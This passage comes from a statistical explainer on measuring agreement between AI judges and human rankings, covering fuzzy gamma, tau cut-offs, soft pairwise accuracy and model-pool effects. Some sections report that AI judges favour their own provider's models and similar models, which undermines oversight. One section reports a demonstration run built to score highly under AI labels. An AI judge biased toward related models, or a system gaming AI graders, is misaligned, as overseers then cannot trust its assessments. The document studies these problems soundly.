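With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, swapping the middle two has no effect, because 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0. This may surprise a user who gave the step between them half weight. Henzgen and Hüllermeier also allow using the largest weight between two places instead of the sum. With the product t-norm, that lowers the value for swapping the top two from 0.42 to 0.34.

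As in Kumar and Vassilvitskii's measure, the weights don't have to decrease from top to bottom. To compare only the top $k$ places, a special case, Henzgen and Hüllermeier set the first $k-1$ weights to 1 and the others to 0. This separates the top $k$ places from one another, but it also ties place $k$ with everything below it. If $k = 3$, for example, separating third place from fourth requires setting the third weight to 1 as well.

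### Results that rest on a few pairs

Partial ties shrink the denominator, so a small part of the ranking can determine the whole coefficient. Judge A, which moves the best of eight models down to fourth place, and judge B, which swaps neighbours throughout, show how far this can go. When the weights are all 0 or 1, every pair counts fully or not at all:

| Steps with a weight of 1 | Judge A (pairs counted) | Judge B (pairs counted) |
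|---|---|---|
| All seven | **0.79** (28) | 0.71 (28) |
| First to second and second to third | 0.50 (8) | **0.85** (13) |
| Second to third only | 0.67 (6) | **1.00** (12) |
| First to second only | −1.00 (1) | −1.00 (1) |

Which judge scores better depends on the weights. In the last row, both judges get −1, the worst possible value, because of a single pair, the panel's first choice and the judge's first choice. Any evaluator that puts the wrong model first would also get −1, even if it ranks the best model second.

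A high value can be just as misleading. The third row tests whether a judge finds the right two models for a shortlist, in either order. Judge A finds one of the two and gets 0.67. With 100 models instead of eight, a judge that found one of the two would get a scaled gamma of 0.98, from 97 concordant pairs and one discordant pair. The number of correct models on the shortlist is easier to interpret.

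Unrelated rankings don't always score zero on average either. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and the product t-norm, the average coefficient over all 24 possible orders of four models is −0.05. With eight models and weight only on the first step, it is −0.75. Values from different sets of weights are therefore hard to compare without standardisation, which is the subject of *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025).

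Scaled gamma also treats real ties as gamma does. In the four-model example, an evaluator that ties W and X and orders the rest correctly gets 1.00, although it has not ordered the pair with the most weight. Henzgen and Hüllermeier acknowledge that ties created by the weights and ties already in the rankings should arguably be treated differently. A study that uses either fuzzy measure should report $\tilde C + \tilde D$ as a share of all pairs, since a coefficient based on 5 per cent of the possible weight is much weaker evidence than one based on 90 per cent.

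### Tests of scaled gamma

The 2023 paper leaves empirical comparisons to future work, but two earlier versions include small ones. In *Weighted Rank Correlation Measures Based on Fuzzy Order Relations*, Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2013) mapped 409 students by how similarly they ranked 16 personal goals. Clusters appeared with scaled gamma for some choices of weights, but not with tau or rho. They suggest that the clusters correspond to students with similar moral concepts, but they don't check this against other information about the students, so the clusters could be a product of the weights.

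The first experiment in *Weighted Rank Correlation* (Henzgen and Hüllermeier, 2015) used four groups of artificial rankings of 30 items. A program assigned each ranking to a group based on the rankings most similar to it. Scaled gamma did slightly better than Kumar and Vassilvitskii's weighted measure, followed by Shieh's weighted tau and then ordinary tau. But the researchers had made the middle places unreliable when they generated the data, and then gave those places low weights. The experiment therefore shows that suitable weights help someone who already knows which places are unreliable.

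The second experiment is better evidence for scaled gamma itself. One of 12 items was moved to first place from successively lower places, using six sets of weights. The correlation should fall with each extra place, and fall most where the weights are high. Only scaled gamma behaved this way for all six sets. When the weights fell from top to bottom, Kumar and Vassilvitskii's measure penalised the later steps more heavily, when it should have penalised them less. Shieh's measure multiplies the weights of the two places, so an item in a low-weight place has little influence in any pair.

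### The "fuzzy ranks" of 2013

In the 2013 translation contest, "fuzzy" referred to a simpler method. Macháček and Bojar thought Spearman's rho penalised metrics too heavily for reversing two systems of very similar quality. They therefore gave each system a fuzzy rank, which was the average rank of all the systems that human judgements did not show to be significantly better or worse than it. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between these ranks and the metric's scores.

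Suppose the first system is significantly better than the third, but the second doesn't differ significantly from either. Their fuzzy ranks are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which are closer together than 1, 2 and 3 but not tied. Unlike fuzzy gamma, this method uses no t-norm or graded order, and it makes only the human ranking fuzzy.

Using fuzzy ranks instead of rho made little difference to the results. For translation into English, METEOR came first by both measures. UMEANT was behind DEPREF-ALIGN on rho, with 0.928 against 0.931, but ahead on fuzzy ranks, with 0.930 against 0.924. These differences are well within the margin of error of about 0.012 that Macháček and Bojar give for rho.

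They also tried grouping the systems into clusters and treating each cluster as a tie, which had a larger effect. For translation out of English, SIMPBLEU-RECALL ranked first by both rho and fuzzy ranks among the metrics that covered every language pair. With clusters, a version of NIST overtook it, 0.863 to 0.856.

### Use in AI evaluation

As of late 2026, no published evaluation of AI judges, metrics or benchmarks appears to use fuzzy gamma or scaled gamma. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes Spearman's, Kendall's and Pearson's coefficients as the dominant way to validate AI judges. The study compared an AI judge with 16 managers and also reported how often the judge's score was within one point of the managers' average on a five-point scale. This measure tolerates small differences too, but with a strict cutoff at one point.

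*LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) applies fuzzy logic to the criteria for rating clinical conversations, such as professionalism and medical relevance. Despite the similar name, it measures agreement with people using accuracy and related scores, not a fuzzy rank correlation.

*Predictable Scaling* (2026) comes closer. It uses Spearman's rho to compare predicted and actual performance gaps across a set of hypotheses, after leaving out every hypothesis whose actual gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Hypotheses just above that cut-off still count in full. If two hypotheses have large but nearly equal gaps, both stay in and their order affects rho, whereas fuzzy gamma would give that pair less weight.

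Near-ties also matter in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Vigna's weighted tau to compare the most accurate internal components of a general language model and a medical one. In one comparison, the general model's top two components are both 75.52 per cent accurate, and the third and fourth differ by only 0.07 percentage points. A top-weighted measure gives these places the most weight. Scaled gamma with high weights at the top would do the same, because it uses only the ranks. Fuzzy gamma could discount the small differences, but it wouldn't give the top any extra weight.

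A small Python package implements scaled gamma. It had two stars and no releases on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *weighted_rank_correlation* page. One example in its instructions is meant to emphasise the bottom of the ranking, but the weights fall from 1 at the top to 0.25 at the bottom, which emphasises the top.

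## Noise, disagreeing humans and cut-offs for good agreement

An AI judge's ranking can differ from a human ranking because the judge performs poorly, because there are too few votes, or because people disagree with one another. Fuzzy gamma discounts small differences using a tolerance that the user chooses. Significance tests and resampling instead use the data to estimate how much to trust each difference, but they also require choices, such as whether to resample the models or only the questions.

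### Few models give a coarse coefficient

Nine models form 36 pairs, so tau can take only 37 values, and each pair that changes order moves it by 2/36, or 0.056. A judge's tau cannot fall between 0.778 and 0.833, so a cut-off of 0.8 allows at most three discordant pairs.

Unrelated rankings also often have a tau well away from zero. Over all possible orders of $n$ models, the standard deviation of tau is

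$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

| Models | Pairs | Change in tau from one swapped pair | Standard deviation for unrelated rankings | Lowest tau that chance reaches less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.056 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

GPT-6 Luna's tau of 0.17 for ranking nine models is no evidence of agreement, because a random order scores at least that high 31 per cent of the time. A random order reaches 0.67 only 0.6 per cent of the time, and 0.89 about once in 8,000 tries.

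Beating chance is an easy test, though. With nine models, a judge with a tau of 0.5 passes it despite putting one pair in four in the wrong order. People who want to replace human raters usually need to know how precise the estimate is and whether one judge is reliably better than another.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a coefficient would vary if researchers repeated the study. The analyst draws a sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The analyst recalculates both rankings and the coefficient from this sample, and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the resulting coefficients.

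The meaning of the interval depends on what the analyst resamples:

| Resampled | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Items, such as questions or votes | How well would the evaluator agree on the same models with other items? |
| Models | How well would it agree on other models with the same items? |
| Both | How well would it agree in a new study with other models and other items? |

Han and Kim resampled the votes within each pair of models. The median tau of their five judges was 0.667, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.556 to 0.722. The whole interval is below the 0.8 they had predicted, so chance variation in the votes probably does not explain the shortfall. But the interval applies only to these nine models.

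With so few models, resampling them gives a much less stable result. A resample of nine contains about six different models on average, and the copies of a model tie with each other in both rankings. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking had a tau of 0.889 and a rho of 0.967 against the human ranking, which together are possible only if the two rankings differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. In about a third of resamples, at least one model from each swapped pair is missing, and tau-b is 1. In others, a swapped pair appears several times, and tau-b is far lower.

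Resampling both models and questions usually gives the widest interval. That interval also fits a claim such as "this judge can replace our raters", because the judge will have to rank new models on new questions.

Checking whether two evaluators' intervals overlap can miss a real difference between them. Both are tested on the same models, items and human scores, so they tend to do well or badly in the same resamples, and the difference between them can be more certain than either value. The 2025 translation contest, as Lavie describes it, therefore tested the differences directly with a permutation test. If two metrics are equally good, randomly exchanging their scores should make no systematic difference. The test exchanges scores 1,000 times and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one.

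### The same comparisons, judged by five models

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, prompt, sample and analysis code before they collected the judges' verdicts for the main sample. They chose nine models with enough votes in Chatbot Arena, which gave them direct comparisons for 33 of the 36 pairs. Their one important change afterwards was to drop a sixth judge. They give a logistical reason, but they had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges.

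The table adds two columns calculated from the published coefficients. The last column shows the average gap, in places, between the models in a discordant pair in the human ranking.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa, single votes | Tau | Rho | Discordant pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.0 |
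| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.5 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku confused only systems in neighbouring places. Sonnet and Opus made larger errors, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth when people had ranked it seventh. The systems Luna confused were almost as far apart as those a random ranking would confuse, which average 3.3 places apart. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model.

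The prediction fails even without Luna. The median tau of the remaining judges is 0.778, below 0.8, though this is only the midpoint between two judges at 0.667 and two at 0.889. The majority vote also reached 0.778, so it did worse than either of the best two judges.

Han and Kim ran simulations that kept each judge's share of ties and rate of agreement with human votes but made its disagreements random. Every judge's actual tau was consistent with such random errors. However, a comparison by provider revealed systematic preferences. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did, and Flash-Lite scored Google's 0.155 higher. Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored Anthropic's models 0.104 lower than voters did. Flash-Lite had one of the two best rankings despite its clear preference for its own provider's models.

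More verdicts from the same judge can't correct a preference of this kind. Han and Kim checked this on 23 pairs in which one side won at least 60 per cent of the human votes. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the same winner as the full human vote on 22 pairs. Human votes were noisier, and eight pairs needed samples of 50 or more. Luna still failed to pick the human winner reliably on 16 pairs at the largest sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts.

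Adding a second judge from another provider helped only when one of the judges was bad. Human votes showed a significant difference between the two models in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the human conclusion on 22 of these pairs and were wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree didn't improve accuracy. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors, but left conclusions on only eight of the 23 pairs. A user without human votes couldn't tell whether one of the judges was bad.

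The human ranking is also uncertain. Of the 36 pairs, 13 lacked either a significant human preference or any direct comparison. If the human order of those 13 were pure chance, even an excellent judge would disagree with about half of them, and its tau would average about 0.64. Two judges had only two discordant pairs, so the human ranking must be more reliable than that, but some of the other judges' disagreement may still be due to noise in the votes. Opus had a significant preference on 17 of the 23 pairs with a significant human preference, and it agreed with people on 15 of those 17. Only two disagreements were significant for both Opus and people, but tau counts six discordant pairs at full weight.

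### Soft pairwise accuracy

Soft pairwise accuracy reduces the weight of such doubtful pairs. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. They argue that people who compare two translation systems should check whether the difference is significant, so a good metric should match human scores in certainty as well as in order. For $n$ systems,

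$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

where $p^h_{ij}$ and $p^m_{ij}$ are the human and metric p-values for system $i$ being better than system $j$. A value near 0 favours $i$ and a value near 1 favours $j$. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 turns the formula into plain pairwise accuracy.

An invented example shows where the p-values come from. Two systems translate five segments, and each cell gives the first system's score minus the second's.

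| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +3 | +2 | +4 | +1 | −1 | +9 | 3/32 = 0.09 |
| Metric one | +2 | −1 | +3 | −2 | +1 | +3 | 11/32 = 0.34 |
| Metric two | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 23/32 = 0.72 |

If the two systems were equally good, which of them got which score on a segment would be random. Swapping the two scores reverses the sign of the difference, so five segments allow 32 combinations of signs. Only three combinations give a human total of +9 or more, so the human p-value is 3/32. For metric one, 11 combinations give +3 or more, so the p-value is 11/32.

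Metric one scores the right system higher, but with less certainty than the human ratings, so it gets a credit of 1 − |0.09 − 0.34| = 0.75. Metric two scores the wrong system higher by a tiny margin and gets 0.375. Plain pairwise accuracy would give them 1 and 0. Real test sets have too many segments to try every combination, so Thompson and colleagues use 1,000 random ones.

Plain pairwise accuracy also has too few possible values. The English–German data from 2022 had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs. The 21 metrics all had accuracies between 0.626 and 0.813, and they shared only 11 different values, with five metrics in one tie. Thompson and colleagues compared the two measures on six data sets:

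| Data | Metrics | Distinct values, plain / soft | Significant comparisons, plain / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 21 | 11 / 21 | 108 / 163 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 21 | 12 / 21 | 150 / 177 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 20 | 10 / 20 | 88 / 133 |
| 2023 English–German | 25 | 12 / 24 | 171 / 206 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 25 | 11 / 25 | 180 / 224 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 25 | 12 / 25 | 186 / 229 |

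The soft version gave every metric its own value, apart from two whose scores were identical in the data. On average, it detected 31 per cent more statistically significant differences between metrics. Its ranking of metrics also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems, and its confidence intervals were narrower for the same number of segments.

Lavie reports a similar gain from the 2025 contest. The soft version divided the metrics into 20 groups, with a significant difference marking the start of each, while plain accuracy produced 10. The values hardly changed, with GPT-4.1 at 0.849 under both and no metric's average over the language pairs with reference translations changing by more than 0.033. However, the grouping procedure can put two metrics in different groups even if they don't differ significantly from each other.

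Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so researchers check a new measure for stability and for how many differences it can detect. Gao and colleagues use the same two checks for their measure of how much human annotation a metric saves. Both checks test precision but not correctness, so a measure that rewarded longer translations could pass them.

Soft pairwise accuracy can also penalise a metric for having less statistical uncertainty than the human scores. Suppose the human p-value for a pair of systems is 0.30 because the raters scored few segments. A metric that detects the same difference with a p-value of 0.01 gets a credit of 0.71, while a noisier metric with a p-value of 0.30 gets full credit. If more human scores then lowered the human p-value to 0.01, the two credits would swap. The measure therefore depends on the size of the human study. With a very large study, the p-values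 for all pairs of systems that really differ approach 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy gives nearly the same result as plain pairwise accuracy.

### How the translation contest changed its measure

The soft version is the fourth main measure that WMT has used to compare metrics at the system level. Thompson and colleagues trace the changes from 2007:

| Years | Main measure | What it improved | What remained or came back |
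|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman's rho | Makes few assumptions about the scores | Ignores how far apart two systems are in quality |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson's correlation | Uses the size of the differences | A few very bad systems can dominate |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Limits the effect of outliers and matches the choice between two systems | Ignores the size of the differences again |
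| From 2024 | Soft pairwise accuracy | Gives partial credit where the order is uncertain | Depends on the number of segments |

The organisers had noticed rho's weakness by 2013, when they tried to fix it with fuzzy ranks and clusters of systems. They also added confidence intervals that year, but resampled only the human judgements. After the switch to Pearson's correlation, the 2015 organisers compared it with rho and found that rho was unstable when systems were similar. In 2016 they adopted the Williams test, which is designed for two correlations that share the same human scores. They reported Kendall's tau as an extra measure in 2020 and made pairwise accuracy, which is tau on another scale, the main measure in 2021.

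That last change solved the problem with outliers but lost what the 2014 change had gained. The soft version recovers part of that gain, because large differences tend to have p-values near 0 or 1. It also limits the effect of outliers, because once a system is clearly worse than another, making it even worse can't push the p-value past 0 or 1.

The contest kept soft pairwise accuracy in 2025 and probably in 2026, since WMT (2026) describes its 2026 task as similar to the previous year's, again with separate rankings for segments and systems. But according to WMT (2026), annotators now see three models' translations at once and mark the errors in each before scoring it from 0 to 100, so values from the two years aren't strictly comparable. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a related contest, names soft pairwise accuracy as its system-level measure for 2026, and *Mind Which Bird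 You Favour* uses it as its main measure.

### When people disagree with one another

Soft pairwise accuracy allows for uncertainty in averages over many segments. Uncertainty is harder to handle for single items, because two people may label the same answer differently. Researchers therefore often compare an AI judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. If the two values are similar, the judge seems as good as a person.

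Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Correlation* that an AI judge can appear to do as well as a person when it doesn't. Suppose two people answer yes or no about each item. When they disagree, any third answer matches one of them, even if it comes from tossing a coin. Now suppose they agree on 70 per cent of items, and an AI judge gets 20 per cent of those wrong. On average, the judge agrees with each person on 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 per cent of items. It therefore looks slightly better than a person, despite its errors on the items on which the two people agree.

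Elangovan and colleagues therefore split the data by how much people agreed. In MNLI, one of their data sets, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the AI judge.

| Items | Share of items | Between people | Between AI and human majority |
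|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the AI judge seems to do about as well as people. But it did much worse than people on items where people agreed with each other, and seemed better only on items where they disagreed.

The method itself produces part of this pattern. Alpha between people must be 1.00 on items chosen because everyone agreed, so a judge that makes even one mistake will score lower. A sixth person would probably make some mistakes too. The comparison on the disputed items is also uneven, because the AI's answer is compared with the majority answer of five people, while each person is compared with other individuals. A fairer test would include another person whose labels weren't used to select the items or form the majority.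 Still, an alpha of 0.83 on the items where everyone agreed means that the judge makes errors that human disagreement can't explain.

Rank correlations can give a different impression of the same data. Three experts marked 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, and Mistral Large 2 was one of the AI judges:

| Summaries | Alpha | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| All three experts gave the same mark (12%) | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

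On the summaries where the experts agreed, alpha fell but rho and tau rose, probably because the experts agreed most often on the extreme marks. Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the median expert mark was 5 for more than 24 per cent of the summaries. Alpha falls when a judge uses the wrong part of the scale, while rho and tau depend only on the order. Mistral therefore ranked summaries better where the experts agreed than it did overall, but its marks would mislead anyone who wanted to know how good a particular summary was.

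The choice of human reference can also change which judge ranks first. On summaries where the experts disagreed about relevance, Mistral had the highest rho with the experts' median mark, at 0.42 against 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet. With a single expert's marks as the reference, Sonnet led by 0.22 to 0.19.

Later studies have also found that AI judges err on items where people agree. In *NormasTCU*, four experts labelled search results from a collection of Brazilian legal documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. They were unanimous on 437 of the 812 results. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same label as the experts for about 75 per cent of these, and GPT-5 mini for about 57 per cent. The errors mostly overstated relevance. Every expert had called 360 of the results irrelevant, but GPT-5 mini labelled nearly half of those partially relevant or relevant.

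The same two models matched at least one expert in 80 to 85 per cent of the 225 cases where the experts differed by one level. This rate is higher, but a random guess would match two thirds of the time in these cases, because two of the three possible labels counted as a match.

Chatbot Arena usually has only one vote per comparison, so this kind of split is impossible. Han and Kim found that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8 per cent of the comparisons where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 per cent. The three judges may share a bias, or the voters may have made choices that most people would reject, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which voters agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve AI judges only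 60.6 per cent of the time.

### Where the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.8 come from

Many studies of search systems call two rankings equivalent if tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. *NormasTCU* attributes both cut-offs to Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at the US standards institute NIST, which runs the TREC contests.

The cut-off of 0.9 makes sense given TREC's own data. People disagree about which documents are relevant, so the ranking of search systems depends a little on who labelled the documents. A NIST slide about the eighth TREC gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on different assessors' labels, and 0.956 between those rankings and one based on labels that settled the disagreements. A tau of 0.9 is therefore not far below the agreement between different assessors' rankings, at least for that contest.

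It has no such meaning elsewhere. For a start, the number of discordant pairs that a cut-off allows depends on the number of models:

| Models | Discordant pairs allowed at 0.9 | Discordant pairs allowed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 39 | 78 |

With five models, only a perfect ranking reaches a Kendall's tau of 0.9. With nine, a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped would pass that cut-off, but Haiku and Flash-Lite would both fail because they each swapped two pairs. Their Spearman's rho of 0.97 would pass easily, so a suitable cut-off depends on the coefficient as well as the number of models.

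NormasTCU shows how much else can vary within a single study. It ranked 15 search systems on 46 queries, separately with the labels from each expert and each AI model. The reference ranking used the average of the experts' labels. The study did this with four scoring measures: precision and recall over the first ten results, NDCG, and mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how early the first relevant document appears. The table gives tau with the reference ranking. The AI models in the table had to write a short justification before choosing a label.

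| Labels from | Precision | Recall | NDCG | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Expert 2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Expert 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Expert 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

By the usual convention, the same GPT-5 mini labels give an equivalent ranking under NDCG and reciprocal rank but not under precision or recall. Precision and recall over ten results are less stable because this collection has only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so losing one from the first ten changes the score a lot.

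Two of the four experts also fall below the 0.8 cut-off on recall, NDCG and reciprocal rank. All four are auditors who helped to curate the documents, so it would be odd to conclude that they can't recognise a relevant one. Experts 2 and 4 left 99 and 87 results unlabelled, which probably explains some of their low values. However, each expert's labels are part of the reference average, which raises the experts' values but not the AI models'. These opposing effects make it hard to tell from the table whether the AI models did better than a typical expert.

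The most accurate labels didn't always give the best ranking either. When the models gave labels without justifications, DeepSeek's were closer to the experts' average than GPT-5 mini's, with a mean error of 0.46 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the ranking from DeepSeek's labels had a tau of 0.81 under NDCG, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini's labels were too high, but raising every search system's labels by a similar amount doesn't necessarily change the systems' order.

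Tau is also subject to sampling error, which NormasTCU estimated by resampling its 46 queries 10,000 times and calculating 90 per cent intervals. For reciprocal rank, the intervals for GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 were entirely above 0.9. For NDCG, DeepSeek with justifications was the only AI model whose interval was entirely above 0.9. A tau of 0.90 or 0.92 from 46 queries is therefore often compatible with a true value below the cut-off. The intervals don't show how tau might change with different search systems, and eight of the 15 systems used were versions of the same keyword method, BM25.

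A cut-off taken from the same study would avoid most of these problems. For each expert, the analyst could rank the systems using that expert's labels and compare the ranking with a reference built from the other three experts' labels. The analyst would then compare the AI model's ranking with the same references, using the same systems and queries and leaving out the same missing labels. If the model's tau is usually at least as high as the left-out expert's, the model could replace one expert in that setting, whether the tau values are near 0.9 or near 0.6.

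## How the set of models compared changes the result

A model pool is the set of models included when comparing two rankings. In a broad pool, most pairs contain a strong model and a weak one, and nearly any evaluator orders those correctly. When researchers dropped the weaker systems or counted only closely matched pairs, the correlation sometimes fell by almost half or more, even with the same evaluator. The choice of coefficient usually mattered less, though it determines how much a few extreme models can affect the result.

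### Why weak models raise tau

Suppose an AI judge orders four strong models at random. Its expected tau with the human ranking is zero, because on average it gets three of the six pairs right. Now add four much weaker models, which differ so clearly in quality that the judge puts each of them in the right place. This adds 22 concordant pairs, 16 between a strong and a weak model and six between two weak ones. The judge still can't tell the strong models apart, but its expected tau is now (25 − 3)/28 = 0.79.

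The number of discordant pairs stays the same while the total grows. If $n$ models have a tau of $\tau_n$, and weaker models that the evaluator places perfectly bring the total to $N$, then

$$\tau_N = 1 - (1-\tau_n)\,\frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Other measures react differently to the same four weak models:

| Expected value | Four strong models | With four weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Tau (and gamma) | 0 | 0.79 |
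| Rho | 0 | 0.88 |
| Tau_AP | 0 | 0.57 |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Rho rises most because the easy pairs are mostly far apart in the ranking, and tau_AP rises less because the easy pairs all involve the lower places. RBO doesn't change, but its average for random orders does. Two random orders of four models have an average RBO of 0.63, while two random orders of eight average 0.39. An RBO of 0.63 is therefore no better than chance with four models, but suggests agreement with eight. Fuzzy gamma would not solve the problem either, since it gives distant pairs full weight.

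Including weak models makes sense when the judge will be used to screen out bad models, because the user needs to know whether it recognises them. The resulting correlation is misleading if the judge will have to choose only among strong models.

### AI relevance labels for 75 search systems

The TREC contest of 2024 included a task on finding passages for AI-written answers. Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance labels for this task with labels from UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade each passage. The two rankings of 75 search systems had a tau of 0.89, and they concluded that the AI labels could replace the human ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed and recalculated tau for smaller pools, keeping the systems that human labels ranked highest:

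| Systems | Pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 2,775 | 0.89 |
| Top 60 | 1,770 | 0.84 |
| Top 20 | 190 | 0.51 |
| Top 15 | 105 | 0.56 |

The first step is almost exactly what the formula predicts. If the AI labels had placed the 15 weakest systems perfectly, a tau of 0.84 among the other 60 would have become 0.90 among all 75. The weak systems therefore added about a thousand pairs and hardly any errors.

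The fall to 0.51 is more serious because the AI labels put about one in four pairs from the top 20 in the wrong order. But people labelled passages for only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise. The study has no second set of human labels, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the AI labels.

All of these values use the same coefficient, so the pool alone accounts for a difference of 0.38. Switching from tau to rho would typically have a smaller effect, adding about 0.2 at this level of agreement.

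When many systems are compared, tau can also hide a large error on one of them. Clarke's team submitted a run, uwc1, to show how a system could score much higher with AI labels than with human ones. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The run scored 0.81 and ranked fifth with the AI labels, but scored only 0.63 and ranked 28th with the human labels. A move of 23 places creates at least 23 discordant pairs, but that lowers tau over 75 systems by only about 0.02, so the overall tau of 0.89 doesn't reveal the error.

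### When the judge resembles the systems it scores

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a contest in which every team uses the evaluation tool, UMBRELA, as part of its system. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scored the new lists with the same labels. Tau with the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and from 0.51 to 0.44 among the top 20. Among the top five it was −0.40, although a random order of five systems gives a tau that low about a quarter of the time.

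Re-sorting also improved the systems according to human labels, so teams would have good reason to do it. But it made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 with the AI labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels. The fall in tau may partly come from this similarity, so the inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tested similarity between judge and system more directly in 2025. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and there were 14 systems: seven that used language models to sort search results, one traditional keyword method, and six artificial "oracle" rankers that sorted results by their human labels, five of them with deliberate errors. The table gives tau between the judge's and people's rankings on two years of TREC data. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

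| Systems compared | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Six oracles | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Seven AI rankers | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The judge ranked AI rankers and oracles reasonably well separately, but failed when they were mixed because it scored every AI ranker above every oracle. Of the 42 pairs that set an AI ranker against an oracle, it got 37 wrong in 2019 and 35 in 2020. Of the other 49 pairs, it got five wrong in 2019 and four in 2020. Adding weak models raises tau only if the evaluator ranks them below the stronger ones, and here the broader pool lowered tau because the judge misplaced the added systems.

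The oracles probably make the bias look larger than it is. They copy the human labels, including any mistakes, so a second panel of people would also have scored them lower than the first panel did. The same researchers found no sign that the judge preferred text that an AI had rewritten.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the scores nine judges gave 39 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, with each judge's measured similarity to each model. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more like itself. Leaving the judge's own answers out of a leaderboard, a common precaution, therefore doesn't remove this bias. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes more generally that agreement between related models is not independent verification.

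Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did, so the effect doesn't simply follow company lines. A study can check for the effect by reporting pairwise accuracy separately for pairs of models of the same kind and pairs of different kinds. A single tau over the whole pool mixes the two, so its value depends on how many models of each kind are included.

### Outliers and Pearson's correlation

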